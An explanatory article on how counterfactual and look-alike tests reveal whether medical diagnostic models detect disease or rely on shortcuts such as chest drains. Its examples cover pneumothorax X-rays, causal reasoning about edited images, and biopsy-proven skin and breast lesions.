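# Counterfactual tests of whether diagnostic AI tracks disease or its appearance

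## Diseases, their signs and what a diagnostic model learns

A diagnostic model is a computer program that takes a patient's record, such as a chest X-ray, a photograph of a mole or a written case history, and returns a diagnosis or a score for how likely a disease is. Developers usually build one by machine learning, in which an algorithm finds patterns that go with the diagnosis in thousands of past cases. Those patterns need not come from the disease. Patients with a given disease also tend to get certain treatments, stay in certain wards and be scanned on certain machines, which all leave traces in the record. A model can therefore do well on past cases while having learned little about the disease. Evaluators look for this problem with counterfactual tests, which use cases where the disease changes while the appearance stays the same, or the reverse.

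### The disease, its signs and its company

Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, is the field's standard example. Air gets into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung shrinks away from the wall. The key finding on an X-ray is the thin line of the lung's outer lining, with a dark gap between it and the chest wall in which no lung markings show (Jain, Kandula and colleagues, *Spontaneous Pneumothorax*, 2025). Doctors often treat the condition by pushing a tube, called a chest drain, through the chest wall to let the air out, and the drain shows up on later X-rays.

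The disease here is the air. The line and the empty gap are signs, meaning visible or written features that a disease produces but other conditions may produce too. The drain is a context cue, meaning something in the input that occurs with the disease in the data but is not part of it. The air causes the line, but the drain is there because a doctor decided to insert it.

Medical images contain many such cues. *RoentMod* (2025), which introduces a program for editing chest X-rays, points to markers that differ between care settings, and to age and sex, which models can estimate from the image. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) notes that in one set of hip X-rays, the identity of the scanner predicted the fracture label perfectly. Photographs of moles may contain rulers, hair or band-aids, and *Ensuring medical AI safety* reports that the band-aids occur mostly beside benign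 lesions. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a subtler cue. The researchers prompted a vision-language model, which takes an image and text and answers in text, to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. Pacemaker wires and the leads of heart monitors were among the features it relied on most, although they are evidence that a doctor suspected illness rather than signs of the illness itself.

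Signs can also mislead. *A Skinfold Imitating a Pneumothorax* (Alayyan, Hammad and Majeed, 2024) describes a man in his late 80s who came to hospital after a fall, with symptoms of pneumonia. His chest X-ray raised the suspicion of a pneumothorax on the left, but a CT scan, which images the chest in slices, ruled it out. The line on the X-ray was a fold of his skin. Such folds form when staff place the X-ray cassette behind a patient whose skin sags. They can be recognised because the shadows of blood vessels continue past the line, according to *Thoracic abnormal air collections in patients in the intensive care unit*. A skin fold is a look-alike, a different condition that shares the signs of the disease. The CT scan served as the reference standard, the independent procedure used to decide whether the disease was present. For other diseases, the reference standard may be a biopsy or a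 period of follow-up.

"Appearance" can mean the signs of a disease or the context cues that accompany it, and relying on each leads to different errors. A model that mistakes a skin fold for a pneumothorax is using the right kind of evidence but not distinguishing it finely enough. A doctor can make the same mistake, and better images or more training cases might fix it. A model that reports a pneumothorax because there is a chest drain has used no evidence of air, and a sharper image would only make the drain easier to detect.

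Reliance on the drain is an example of a shortcut, which is a model's use of a context cue or another condition in place of evidence of the disease in question. Another condition can serve as a shortcut because diseases often occur together. A model for fluid in the lungs might in effect be detecting the enlarged heart that often accompanies it, and *RoentMod* treats such correlations as an underappreciated cause of shortcuts. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped a scattered set of failures under this name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) notes that other writers use the terms spurious correlations, confounders or Clever Hans behaviour, the last named after a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to its questioner's posture.

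Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on the question. *MedQA-MM* (2026), a study of multiple-choice medical questions with images, warns that the same surface cue can be clinically valid in one item and a shortcut in another. A drain, for example, is valid evidence when the question is whether the patient has been treated.

### Why training rewards any clue that works

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues followed a fairly typical procedure in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022). They drew on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,314 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, in which software had extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports. They took up to 24,000 images, half with a pneumothorax and half without, and set a fifth aside for validation. They used the rest to train a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers. The network scored 32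 images at a time, and after each batch an algorithm adjusted the numbers to bring the scores closer to the labels. After ten passes through the images, the researchers kept the version that had done best on the validation set.

The nudging reduces a penalty. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is −log *r* for a case labelled "disease" and −log(1 − *r*) for a case labelled "no disease", where *r* is the case's score, between 0 and 1. A confident wrong score therefore gets a large penalty. An invented example shows what this rewards. Of 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 show a pneumothorax, and 80 of those also show a drain. Of the other 900, 10 show a drain.

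A model that cannot tell the images apart does best by scoring every one 0.10, the overall share of disease, at an average penalty of 0.325 (in natural logarithms). A model that can detect only drains does best by scoring images with a drain 80/90, or 0.89, and images without one 20/910, or 0.02. Its average penalty is 0.128, about three fifths lower. The reduction depends on how often the detected feature appears with and without disease, not on whether that feature is air or a plastic drain. Kina and Petersen (2026) base their account of shortcuts on this point in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*. In their account, ordinary training fits each group of images to that group's own share of disease, which leaves the model overconfident where there is a drain and underconfident where there is none.

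The line of the lung is also in the images and is the better evidence, but a network may still rely on the drain. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, found that a network's choice of feature depends both on how reliably the feature predicts the label and on how easily the network can extract it. A drain is a distinct object, while the edge of a small pneumothorax can be very faint. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) found that simple linear models with standard training relied on the shortcut even when a perfectly predictive feature was available, and that neural networks did the same. The linear models used the shortcut for the many cases where it worked and in effect memorised the rest, so their penalty on the training data still fell to almost nothing. A low training penalty therefore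 doesn't show that a model has found the better evidence.

### What the usual scores measure

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a model classifies as diseased, and specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it classifies as disease-free. Both require a cut-off that turns the model's scores into a yes or a no. The area under the curve (AUC) doesn't require a cut-off. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen disease-free one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

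In the invented example, a model that outputs "pneumothorax" whenever there is a drain is right on 80 + 890 = 970 of the 1,000 images, or 97%. Its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 890/900, or 98.9%. The AUC compares each of the 100 diseased images with each of the 900 others. Of these 90,000 pairs, the model ranks 71,200 correctly and 200 the wrong way round, and 18,600 are ties, which gives an AUC of 0.89. Many readers would think these figures came from a decent pneumothorax detector.

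A second invented model, the line detector, responds to the line of the lung. It misses a fifth of pneumothoraces whether or not there is a drain, finding 64 of the 80 with a drain and 16 of the 20 without. It also raises 10 false alarms, all on images without a drain. Its accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are identical to those of the drain detector. But on the 30 images that show only a drain or only the disease, the line detector gets 26 right and the drain detector gets none.

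In 20 of those 30 errors, the drain detector misses a patient with an untreated collapsed lung (pneumothorax), for whom an alert would matter. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) stress that untreated pneumothoraces are life-threatening, while treated ones are usually benign.

Sensitivity and specificity also vary with the setting. *STARD 2015*, a reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), calls it well established that they depend on how patients present and which tests they have already had. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, the drain detector's sensitivity drops from 80% to zero. If one patient in ten there has a pneumothorax, the detector will still be right 90% of the time. *Performance evaluation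 of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) defends the AUC against the charge that it misleads, but agrees that it does not fully describe a model's performance.

All these figures also depend on the accuracy of the labels, and a label is often someone's reading of the same image the model received. In *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI for apical periodontitis, an inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In 34 of them, the label was a reading of the same image or came from a source they could not establish. One commercial platform had a sensitivity of 92.3% against the consensus of people reading the same images, but 47.9% against an independent three-dimensional scan. When labels come from the image alone, a look-alike that the reader mistakes for the disease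 is labelled as a case, and a model that repeats the error is scored as correct.

### Four cells, two of them thin

Crossing the disease (present or absent) with the appearance (present or absent) gives four cells. With the drain as the appearance, the invented example fills them like this:

| | Drain visible | No drain visible |
|---|---|---|
| **Pneumothorax** | 80 images; drain detector right | 20 images; drain detector wrong |
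| **No pneumothorax** | 10 images; drain detector wrong | 890 images; drain detector right |

The same grid works when the appearance is a sign. The skin fold goes at the bottom left because it produces a line without a pneumothorax. A pneumothorax with no visible line, which can happen when the patient is lying on their back, goes at the top right.

An evaluator who wants to know what a model has learned needs the images in the top-right and bottom-left cells, which make up 3% of the total. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the share at 3%. Developers normally split one collection at random into a training set and a test set, so features that occur together in training also occur together in the test. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the consequence with a toy network that distinguished stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always sat at the top right or bottom left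 and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing once the positions varied, because it had learned location and not shape. Testing it on more pictures with the original layout could not have revealed this, because sorting by location and sorting by shape give the same answers on those pictures.

Real collections vary in how many images show a pneumothorax without a drain, or a drain without a pneumothorax. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a drain in 80% of the pneumothoraces in a public test set from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The test images that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues assembled included no drains without a pneumothorax. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) lists 973 pneumothoraces without a drain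 and 10,494 disease-free images with one among 25,596 NIH test images. I would not rely heavily on the larger number, because a classifier supplied the drain labels for the disease-free images, and three of the five images inspected contained a drain that the label had missed.

The number of look-alikes in a study depends on which disease-free patients it recruits. A comparison group of only healthy people includes hardly any, and Bossuyt and colleagues warn that accuracy estimates from such a group may not apply in the clinic.

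Having enough images in every cell doesn't help if the results are combined into a single score. When Kina and Petersen scored them separately, a conventionally trained network had an AUC of 0.995 on images where drain and disease were both present or both absent, but 0.23, far below chance, on images with only one of them.

Two kinds of test deliberately add cases to the thin cells. A disease-changed test changes whether the disease is present while keeping the appearance as fixed as possible, so it compares cases within a column of the table. An appearance-changed test changes how the case looks or reads while keeping the disease fixed, so it compares cases within a row. A model that tracks pneumothorax should change its answer within a column but not within a row, while the drain detector does the opposite.

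Some evaluators search hospital records for suitable patients. Others construct a counterfactual pair, two versions of a case that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one chosen respect, such as an X-ray and a copy with the drain edited out. A model can pass one test and fail the other. For example, a model that responds to any thin line near the chest wall will give the same answer when the drain is edited out, because the line is still there, but it will also report a pneumothorax in the man with the skin fold.

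## The causal logic of a counterfactual test

Editing a drain out of an X-ray is a different change from letting the air out of a chest, and a model should respond to them differently. To interpret a test, an evaluator has to know what changed and what ought to have changed with it. A causal diagram shows this with arrows from causes to their effects. Under the practical definition in *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020), an arrow from A to B means that A directly causes B, so forcing A to take different values changes how likely B is, with everything else held constant.

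### From disease to image

In pneumothorax, the main causal path runs from the air to the shrunken lung, then to the line and the gap on the X-ray. In their causal diagram, Castro and colleagues place the patient's real anatomy, which nobody observes directly, between the disease and the image. The image is an imperfect measurement of that anatomy, so the scanner and its settings also affect the image, but not the anatomy.

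The air can also affect the image through treatment, because it can lead a doctor to insert a drain, which then appears on the X-ray. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) cites a dataset in which more than 70% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, and a 13.2% drop in sensitivity when the evaluation used images without drains. A drain can also raise a model's score when there is no disease. Pedersen and colleagues found that MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, gave disease-free X-rays higher confidence scores for pneumothorax when they showed a drain than when they didn't, although the scores stayed below 0.25 in both cases.

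Three pulmonologists reviewed the causal diagram in *Scaling Generative Foundation Models for Chest Radiography with Rectified Flow Transformers* (2026) and kept arrows in both directions between pneumothorax and support devices. A pneumothorax may require a drain, but inserting a catheter into a central vein can also cause a pneumothorax. The two arrows form a loop, which a causal diagram normally excludes, so users have to choose the direction that fits their question.

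The hospital can also link a disease to the appearance of an image. Suppose a trauma centre sees more collapsed lungs than a local clinic and prints a different marker on its X-rays. The marker and the disease will then be correlated, although neither causes the other. Castro and colleagues give a similar example with prostate scans. If a research dataset contains mostly younger men scanned on a high-resolution machine, while the clinic scans older men on a weaker one, a model may learn to predict cancer from image quality. The way patients enter a dataset can also skew it. Doctors biopsy a mole only if it looks suspicious, so biopsied moles do not represent moles in general.

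All these routes look alike in the data because some image feature correlates with the disease in each. To find out which route a model uses, an evaluator has to change one and hold the others fixed.

### Pearl's three steps on one X-ray

The computer scientist Judea Pearl showed how to calculate answers to questions of the form "what would have happened if". The calculation requires a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and a rule for each variable that computes it from its causes and from background facts, meaning everything relevant that the diagram leaves out. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) sets out the procedure in three steps.

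Given an X-ray of a woman with a pneumothorax and a drain, we can ask what it would have shown if she had never had the pneumothorax.

1. **Abduction.** Infer the background facts from what the X-ray and the record show: the width of her chest, the shape of her ribs, how deeply she had breathed in, and how readily her doctors insert drains. The evidence usually leaves a range of possibilities, so the result is a set of probabilities.
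2. **Action.** Set the pneumothorax to "absent", whatever had caused it, and leave every other rule alone.
3. **Prediction.** Recompute everything that depends on the pneumothorax, using the same background facts. The lung now reaches the chest wall and the line disappears. The drain disappears too, because her doctors had no air to let out.

Without the pneumothorax, the patient would not have needed a chest drain, so the correct counterfactual image shows neither. That image makes a poor test because a drain detector would change its output just as a good model would. Both variables therefore have to be set: a disease-changed test needs the pneumothorax absent and the drain present, and an appearance-changed test needs the reverse. Setting only the drain to "absent" is not enough for the second test, because the lung might have collapsed further without it.

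Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) faced the same choice with pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung, in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*. Their diagram has an arrow from effusion to the patient's position, since people with a severe effusion move less easily and are more often X-rayed lying down. Removing the effusion and recomputing everything can therefore turn a lying X-ray into a standing one. They compared this with an edit that kept the position fixed. The full recomputation is the right way to ask what would have happened to the patient, but keeping the position fixed is a better way to test what a model responds to.

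### Two demands on the output

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, put the appearance-changed test into a formula. Let Z be something that should not affect the prediction, such as the drain. Let X(z) be the input that would have arisen if Z had taken the value z, with all else fixed, and let f be the model. The model is counterfactually invariant to Z if

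f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′, apart from exceptions with zero probability. Their own examples are texts. A model that infers a star rating from a film review should not change its answer when "Adam Sandler" becomes "Hugh Grant".

This equation cannot be checked directly on ordinary data, which contain only one version of each case, but Veitch and colleagues derive a consequence that can be. Where the disease causes the image, an invariant model's scores must be statistically independent of the cue among patients with the same disease status Y, written f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

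The two invented models from the previous section show how the check works. Among patients with a pneumothorax, the drain detector scores 0.89 when there is a drain and 0.02 when there is none, so it fails. The line detector finds 80% of pneumothoraces with or without a drain. Its 10 false alarms all fall on the 890 disease-free images without a drain. At that rate, we would expect only about 0.1 false alarms on the 10 disease-free images with a drain, so the absence of any there is not evidence against the model.

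A model can pass this check and still depend on the drain. For example, a model might output "pneumothorax" only for men with a drain and women without one. If half of the patients in every group are men, it flags 50% of patients with drains and 50% of those without, so the rates match. Yet adding or removing a drain would reverse its answer for every patient. Invariance requires the answer to stay the same in each case, and the check only compares groups, so Veitch and colleagues describe their condition as necessary but not sufficient.

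Counterfactual pairs test a model on individual cases. Xing and colleagues trained ten models, each with a different strength of artificial correlation between effusion and the X-ray view (whether the beam passed from front to back or from back to front). They then edited the view in images and counted how often the effusion prediction changed. The rate rose from 11% with no artificial correlation to 47% with the strongest, while the AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. Some of those changes may come from the editing itself. When the researchers checked view edits made by their main generator, a separate classifier found the original effusion status in only about 73% of the edited images. The rise across the ten models is therefore better evidence of a shortcut than any single rate.

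Invariance is also easy to achieve by ignoring the image altogether. When Veitch and colleagues penalised dependence on the cue too heavily in an experiment with pairs of sentences, the model gave the same answer for every input, and its accuracy on the worst-served group fell to zero. A test therefore needs the opposite demand as well. Write X(d, z) for the input with disease status d (1 for present, 0 for absent) and cue z. Then the score must satisfy

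f(X(1, z)) > f(X(0, z)).

If the model answers only yes or no, its answer must switch from "no" to "yes" when the disease appears. A model that always gives the same answer passes every test that changes only the appearance but fails every test that changes the disease. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Gurram, 2026) uses a score called the Evidence Sensitivity Gap, which is exactly zero for such a model.

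### When the images are the same

The test can require the output to change only when the disease changes the image. If X(1, z) and X(0, z) are the same picture, a model that receives only the image must give the same output for both, or the same probability of each output if its answers are partly random. No image model can detect a pneumothorax that leaves no visible line or other trace, so failing on such a pair is not a sign of a shortcut.

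A disease-changed test is therefore fair only if some evidence of the change remains in the file the model receives, not just in the original scan. Shrinking an X-ray beforehand may erase a hairline sign that a radiologist could see at full size. Gurram, for example, limited images to 768 pixels on the longer side.

More often the two groups of images overlap without being identical, and total-variation distance (TV) measures how far apart they are. Let P be the distribution of images from patients with the disease and Q the distribution from patients without it. For any set of images A, P(A) and Q(A) are the shares of each group that fall in A. TV is the largest possible difference between those shares:

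TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. (For continuous data, mathematicians write "supremum" in place of "maximum".)

The limit on accuracy follows in a few lines. Let A be the set of images that a model classifies as diseased. Its sensitivity is then P(A) and its specificity is 1 − Q(A). With equal numbers of diseased and disease-free cases, accuracy is the average of the two:

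accuracy = ½P(A) + ½(1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½(P(A) − Q(A)) ≤ (1 + TV)/2.

A model reaches this limit by labeling as diseased exactly the images that are more common among diseased patients. *Mimic and Classify* (2018) gives the same result as a minimum error of ½ − ½TV, and calls it folklore because it is so well known. With TV = 0.4, the best possible accuracy is 70%.

An invented set of 200 X-rays shows where such a figure comes from:

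| | Clear line | Faint line | No line |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100 patients with pneumothorax** | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| **100 patients without** | 10 | 30 | 60 |

Suppose that X-rays within a column are indistinguishable. The largest difference in shares is between 50% and 10%, for the clear lines, so TV is 0.4. A model that answers "pneumothorax" only for a clear line correctly classifies 50 of the diseased patients and 90 of the others, or 140 out of 200 (70%). Giving the same answer for faint lines would gain 30 correct answers and lose 30. More training data or a larger network cannot raise accuracy above 70%, because the images contain no more information about the disease. Although 68% accuracy sounds poor, a model that reaches it on this test has used almost all the available evidence.

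Evaluators rarely know the TV of a real test set, but the inequality gives them a lower bound, because it implies that sensitivity + specificity − 1 can never exceed TV. If a radiologist achieves 80% on both measures with the same images, TV must be at least 0.6, allowing for sampling error. A model that achieves only 60% on both has failed to use evidence in the images. If every reader and every model does badly, the result is ambiguous, because the images may lack the evidence.

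Further processing cannot overcome the limit. Gurram proves a version of this for rules that developers apply to a model's outputs, such as referring uncertain cases to a doctor. No such rule can separate images with an erased lesion from images with a control edit better than the outputs already do. A CT scan or a blood test can raise the limit because it adds new information about the patient.

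Given an image, there is some probability that the patient has the disease and some probability that the patient does not. When the groups differ in size, the lowest possible error rate is the smaller of these two probabilities, averaged over all images. *Algorithms and Hardness for Estimating Statistical Similarity* (2025) gives this formula for the Bayes error, the minimum for any classifier. Suppose 100 patients have indistinguishable images and 30 of them have cancer. The two probabilities are then 0.3 and 0.7 for every image, and a model that must answer yes or no does best by answering "no cancer" for everyone, which misses all 30 cancers. Answering "cancer" for everyone would be wrong 70 times, and answering "cancer" at random for 30% of the patients would be wrong 42 times on average. If the model may give a probability instead, it can give 0.3 for each patient, which is as much as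 the images support.

### Depicted disease and actual disease

To decide how an image and its label are causally related, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label could have been different if someone had digitally edited the image before anyone assigned the label. If so, the image is a cause of the label. For example, a dermatologist who classifies moles from photographs as "benign" or "suspicious" might classify an edited photograph differently. A pathologist examining a tissue sample would reach the same diagnosis, because editing a photograph does not change the tissue. In that case, the cancer causes both the image and the biopsy result.

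Radiology reports are harder to classify because, as Castro and colleagues point out, the radiologist may have drawn on blood tests or other results as well as the image. Editing the image would then change only part of the basis for a label taken from the report.

The same reasoning applies to edits made for a test. If software paints healthy-looking skin over a melanoma in a photograph, the right answer to "Does this image show a melanoma?" becomes no, but the right answer to "Does this patient have a melanoma?" is still yes. In the causal diagram, the edit changes the image at the end of the chain but not the disease at the start. Such a test can therefore show whether a model's output depends on visible evidence, but not how often the model would be right about patients.

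The two questions can also have different answers when a disease has several signs. Painting over one sign may leave others in place, so the image still depicts the disease. Gurram had two trainee physicians read a mixture of edited and unedited images without knowing which was which. They reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings of images from which software had supposedly erased the lesion. When a model answers "present" for one of these images, it may be insensitive to the edit or responding to a sign that the edit left behind.

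The distinction also applies to personal characteristics. Xing and colleagues call their edits of age and sex a "counterfactual appearance query", a question about what the X-ray would look like, not about any clinical action. An image editor cannot change the actual disease, which requires different patients, the same patient at another time, or a simulated patient whose disease the evaluator controls. Using real patients is difficult because, as Gurram notes, no clinic can acquire pairs of images that differ only in whether the finding is present.

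### Why data cannot supply the missing version

At any one moment, each patient either has the disease or does not. The other version of that patient's image has to come from a calculation, and data alone do not determine its result. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove the point with a very small example. A coin toss decides whether T is 0 or 1. A hidden background factor U takes any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability. Here are two possible mechanisms for an outcome Y:

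| | When T = 1 | When T = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Order-keeping mechanism** | Y = U | Y = U − 1 |
| **Order-reversing mechanism** | Y = U | Y = −U |

Suppose T is the disease and Y is the brightness of a patch of the image. Under both mechanisms, brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in patients with the disease and between −1 and 0 in the others, so no dataset of patients, however large, can distinguish the mechanisms. But they give different answers about what an individual patient's brightness would have been with the disease. If a patient without the disease has a brightness of −0.2, U must be 0.8 under the order-keeping mechanism, so the brightness with the disease would have been 0.8. Under the order-reversing mechanism, U must be 0.2, so the brightness with the disease would have been 0.2.

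Assuming that Y always rises with U, whatever the value of T, settles the matter, because only the order-keeping mechanism remains. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that this kind of assumption is enough when there is a single background factor with a smooth effect. Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*, add that the result requires a known causal diagram and mutually independent background factors. Their example is the size of the brain's ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces that share the skull with the brain tissue. Age and brain volume explain part of a person's ventricle size and a background factor explains the rest, so under these assumptions a researcher can calculate how large the ventricles would be if the brain had shrunk.

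A whole scan is much harder to handle than a single number. Its background factors, which include the folds of the brain, the depth of the slice and the characteristics of the scanner, may have thousands of dimensions, and "always rises" has no simple meaning there. Vishnubhatla and colleagues describe a counterpart of the assumption for images, but developers must build it into an image generator during training. Running an existing generator backwards to find the code that reproduces a patient's scan does not provide it.

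Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, prove that images and labels alone almost never determine an image counterfactual, and that adding the correct causal diagram is still not enough. In their example, which uses photographs of faces, they consider how likely a young man without grey hair would be to have grey hair if he were older. The probability is 0.4 in the model they take as true, 0 in a rival model that fits the same data, and 0.25 in another that fits the data and shares the true model's causal diagram.

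A convincing edited image does not show that the counterfactual was calculated correctly. *Causal-Adapter* (2025), which introduces a causal image generator, reports that its edits can be reversed to recover the original image well, but acknowledges that this does not guarantee a correct counterfactual. Xing and colleagues likewise acknowledge that observational data cannot directly test their assumption that their diagram omits no common causes.

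Evaluators can settle for less than the one true counterfactual image. Pan and Bareinboim propose naming the features that matter and accepting any edit in which those features change in a way that the data and the causal diagram allow. For a disease-changed test of pneumothorax, the features might be an absent pleural line and an unmoved drain, while the exact texture of the re-expanded lung could vary. The test's validity then depends largely on which features are named. If the ribs are left out and the edit blurs them, a model that responds to blurred ribs will change its output for a reason unrelated to the pneumothorax.

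## Biopsy-proven cases where appearance and diagnosis disagree

To run a disease-changed test with real disease, evaluators collect patients whose lesions look alike but have different diagnoses. A biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue for examination under a microscope, provides a diagnosis that does not come from the photograph. Biopsy-proven test sets still have weaknesses, because doctors choose which lesions to biopsy and pathologists disagree about some results.

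### Finding the look-alikes

Melanoma, a cancer of the skin's pigment cells, usually appears as a dark, unevenly coloured patch. Many seborrhoeic keratoses, which are harmless waxy or warty growths, also look like this. Through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier for examining skin, a keratosis typically has small white cysts, plugged pits and brain-like furrows. Melanomas usually lack these features, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Dermatologic Screening*. A model that responds only to dark, uneven colour will classify both lesions as melanoma.

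Melanomas with little or no pigment, which make up less than 2% of melanomas, cause the opposite error. *Recent advances in dermoscopy* explains that they look almost featureless through a dermatoscope because most of the structures that reveal a melanoma are pigmented. Doctors can mistake them for ordinary moles, growths of small blood vessels or other skin cancers. The most useful remaining signs are a milky red colour and irregular vessels. In the four-cell grid, the pale melanoma has the disease without the sign, the reverse of the dark keratosis.

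To build a test set, an evaluator chooses the sign and defines it before looking at any diagnosis. *More than one shade of pink*, a study of early pale melanomas, includes an example of such a definition. Eight centres contributed 133 lesions that had no melanin, had pigment over at most a quarter of their area, or were only faintly coloured. They included melanomas, benign moles and other growths, including seborrhoeic keratoses, all diagnosed by microscopic examination. The researchers wanted signs that doctors could use, but the same kind of set can test a model.

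Benign lesions need a confirmed diagnosis as much as cancers do. In *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Artificial Intelligence Application for Classification of Melanomas*, Liutkus, Kriukas and colleagues (2023) tested their model on 32 melanomas, 35 moles and 33 seborrhoeic keratoses, all confirmed under the microscope. Doctors normally biopsy a keratosis only if it looks atypical, changes quickly, ulcerates or bleeds. Biopsied keratoses are therefore harder than most to tell from melanoma, which makes them useful for testing a model on look-alikes.

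The evaluator then pairs each cancer with a benign lesion of similar size, on the same part of the body and on similar skin. *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025) describes 792 lesions collected at eight German hospitals. Of the 73 in situ melanomas, which had not grown beyond the outer layer of the skin, 35 were on the face, scalp or neck, compared with only 24 of the 373 moles. Without matching, a model could score well on these lesions partly by recognising facial skin. Age is another possible cue, since 89 of the moles but only 6 of the 272 melanomas came from patients under 35.

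Pairs are naturally scored by the share in which the model rates the cancer as more likely to be malignant. Suppose 100 pairs each contain a dark melanoma and an equally dark keratosis. A model that responds only to darkness will get about 50 right. It will get almost none right if each pair instead contains a pale melanoma and a dark keratosis. The pale-and-dark pairs give the clearer result. A score far below 50% on them suggests that the model relies on colour, whereas a score near 50% on the equally dark pairs might only mean that the photographs contain too little evidence.

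The same design works for the breast. A radial scar is a benign knot of fibrous tissue with strands that spread outwards, and on a mammogram it can look like the star-shaped outline of an invasive cancer. A biopsy distinguishes them. The cancers without this outline are those that radiologists missed at screening and that were found later. Nobody biopsies a breast that looks normal on a mammogram, so the reference standard for those mammograms has to be follow-up.

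Prostate slides pose a different problem because the image shows the biopsy itself. Shrunken but benign glands can resemble cancer. Benign glands usually keep an outer layer of basal cells, which cancerous glands lose, and a special stain can show whether that layer is present. If the model is given only the ordinary slide, the stain provides evidence from outside the image.

### How models do on biopsied lesions

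Models often score well on seborrhoeic keratosis but may do much worse on look-alikes. *An update on the diagnosis and treatment of seborrheic keratosis* cites an AUC of 0.954 on a 2017 challenge set with 50 melanomas, 50 moles and 50 keratoses, and a range of 0.77 to 0.96 across models. But a set assembled by diagnosis can consist mostly of typical examples, with easily visible cysts and pits.

Daneshjou and colleagues (2021), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, described a first version of the Diverse Dermatology Images set, with 440 photographs of lesions that had all been biopsied. They matched lesions on dark skin with lesions on light skin that had the same diagnosis, from patients of the same sex and a similar age. Three models with AUCs of 0.88 to 0.94 in earlier tests had AUCs of only 0.53 to 0.65 on this set. The researchers pointed out that the set included many ambiguous benign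 lesions because it required a biopsy. It also contained rare diseases, and excluding them raised the AUCs to between 0.62 and 0.71.

The matching makes the set better suited to testing the effect of skin tone, which is an appearance-changed test, than to testing look-alikes. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) used all 656 images to compare skin tones. Across four models, it found gaps of 0.10 to 0.18 in balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) between the best and worst skin-tone groups. One model did worst on the lightest skin and another on the darkest. Each group had only 55 to 77 test images, and a best-minus-worst gap is never negative, so chance alone would produce some gap. Unfamiliar diseases had a larger effect. A model trained on skin cancers fell from 0.62 to 0.21 on a separate collection of mostly non-cancer conditions.

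Chiou, Omiye and colleagues, in *Multimodal Image Dataset for AI-based Skin Cancer (MIDAS) Benchmarking*, enrolled 796 patients at two US centres and photographed their lesions at fixed distances and through a dermatoscope. They tested four published models on the 1,046 lesions that had a biopsy:

| Model | Earlier result | Result on MIDAS |
|---|---|---|
| ADAE (melanoma or not) | AUC 0.857, sensitivity 96.8% | AUC 0.82, sensitivity 96.9%, specificity 13.1% |
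| HCI (malignant or not) | Sensitivity 58.7%, specificity 93.3% | Sensitivity 58.2%, specificity 77.5% |
| ModelDerm (malignant or not) | AUC 0.86, sensitivity 62.7%, specificity 90.0% | AUC 0.68, sensitivity 46.8%, specificity 79.0% |
| DeepDerm (three categories) | Accuracy 72.1% | Accuracy 43.3% |

HCI detected almost the same share of cancers as before but raised more false alarms, as one would expect when look-alikes replace easy benign lesions. ModelDerm also missed more cancers. Part of the decline may come from the photography, because moving the camera from 30 to 15 cm raised DeepDerm's sensitivity for cancer from 17% to 30%.

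The dermatologists' first-choice diagnosis separated malignant from benign lesions with a sensitivity of 78.4% and a specificity of 80.0%. They examined the patients in person, so their results do not prove that the photographs contained enough evidence for a correct diagnosis. For 27 lesions, all four models misclassified every tested image, while the dermatologists were right about 51.9% of these lesions. Most of the 27 were basal cell carcinomas or early squamous cell carcinomas, and only one was a melanoma.

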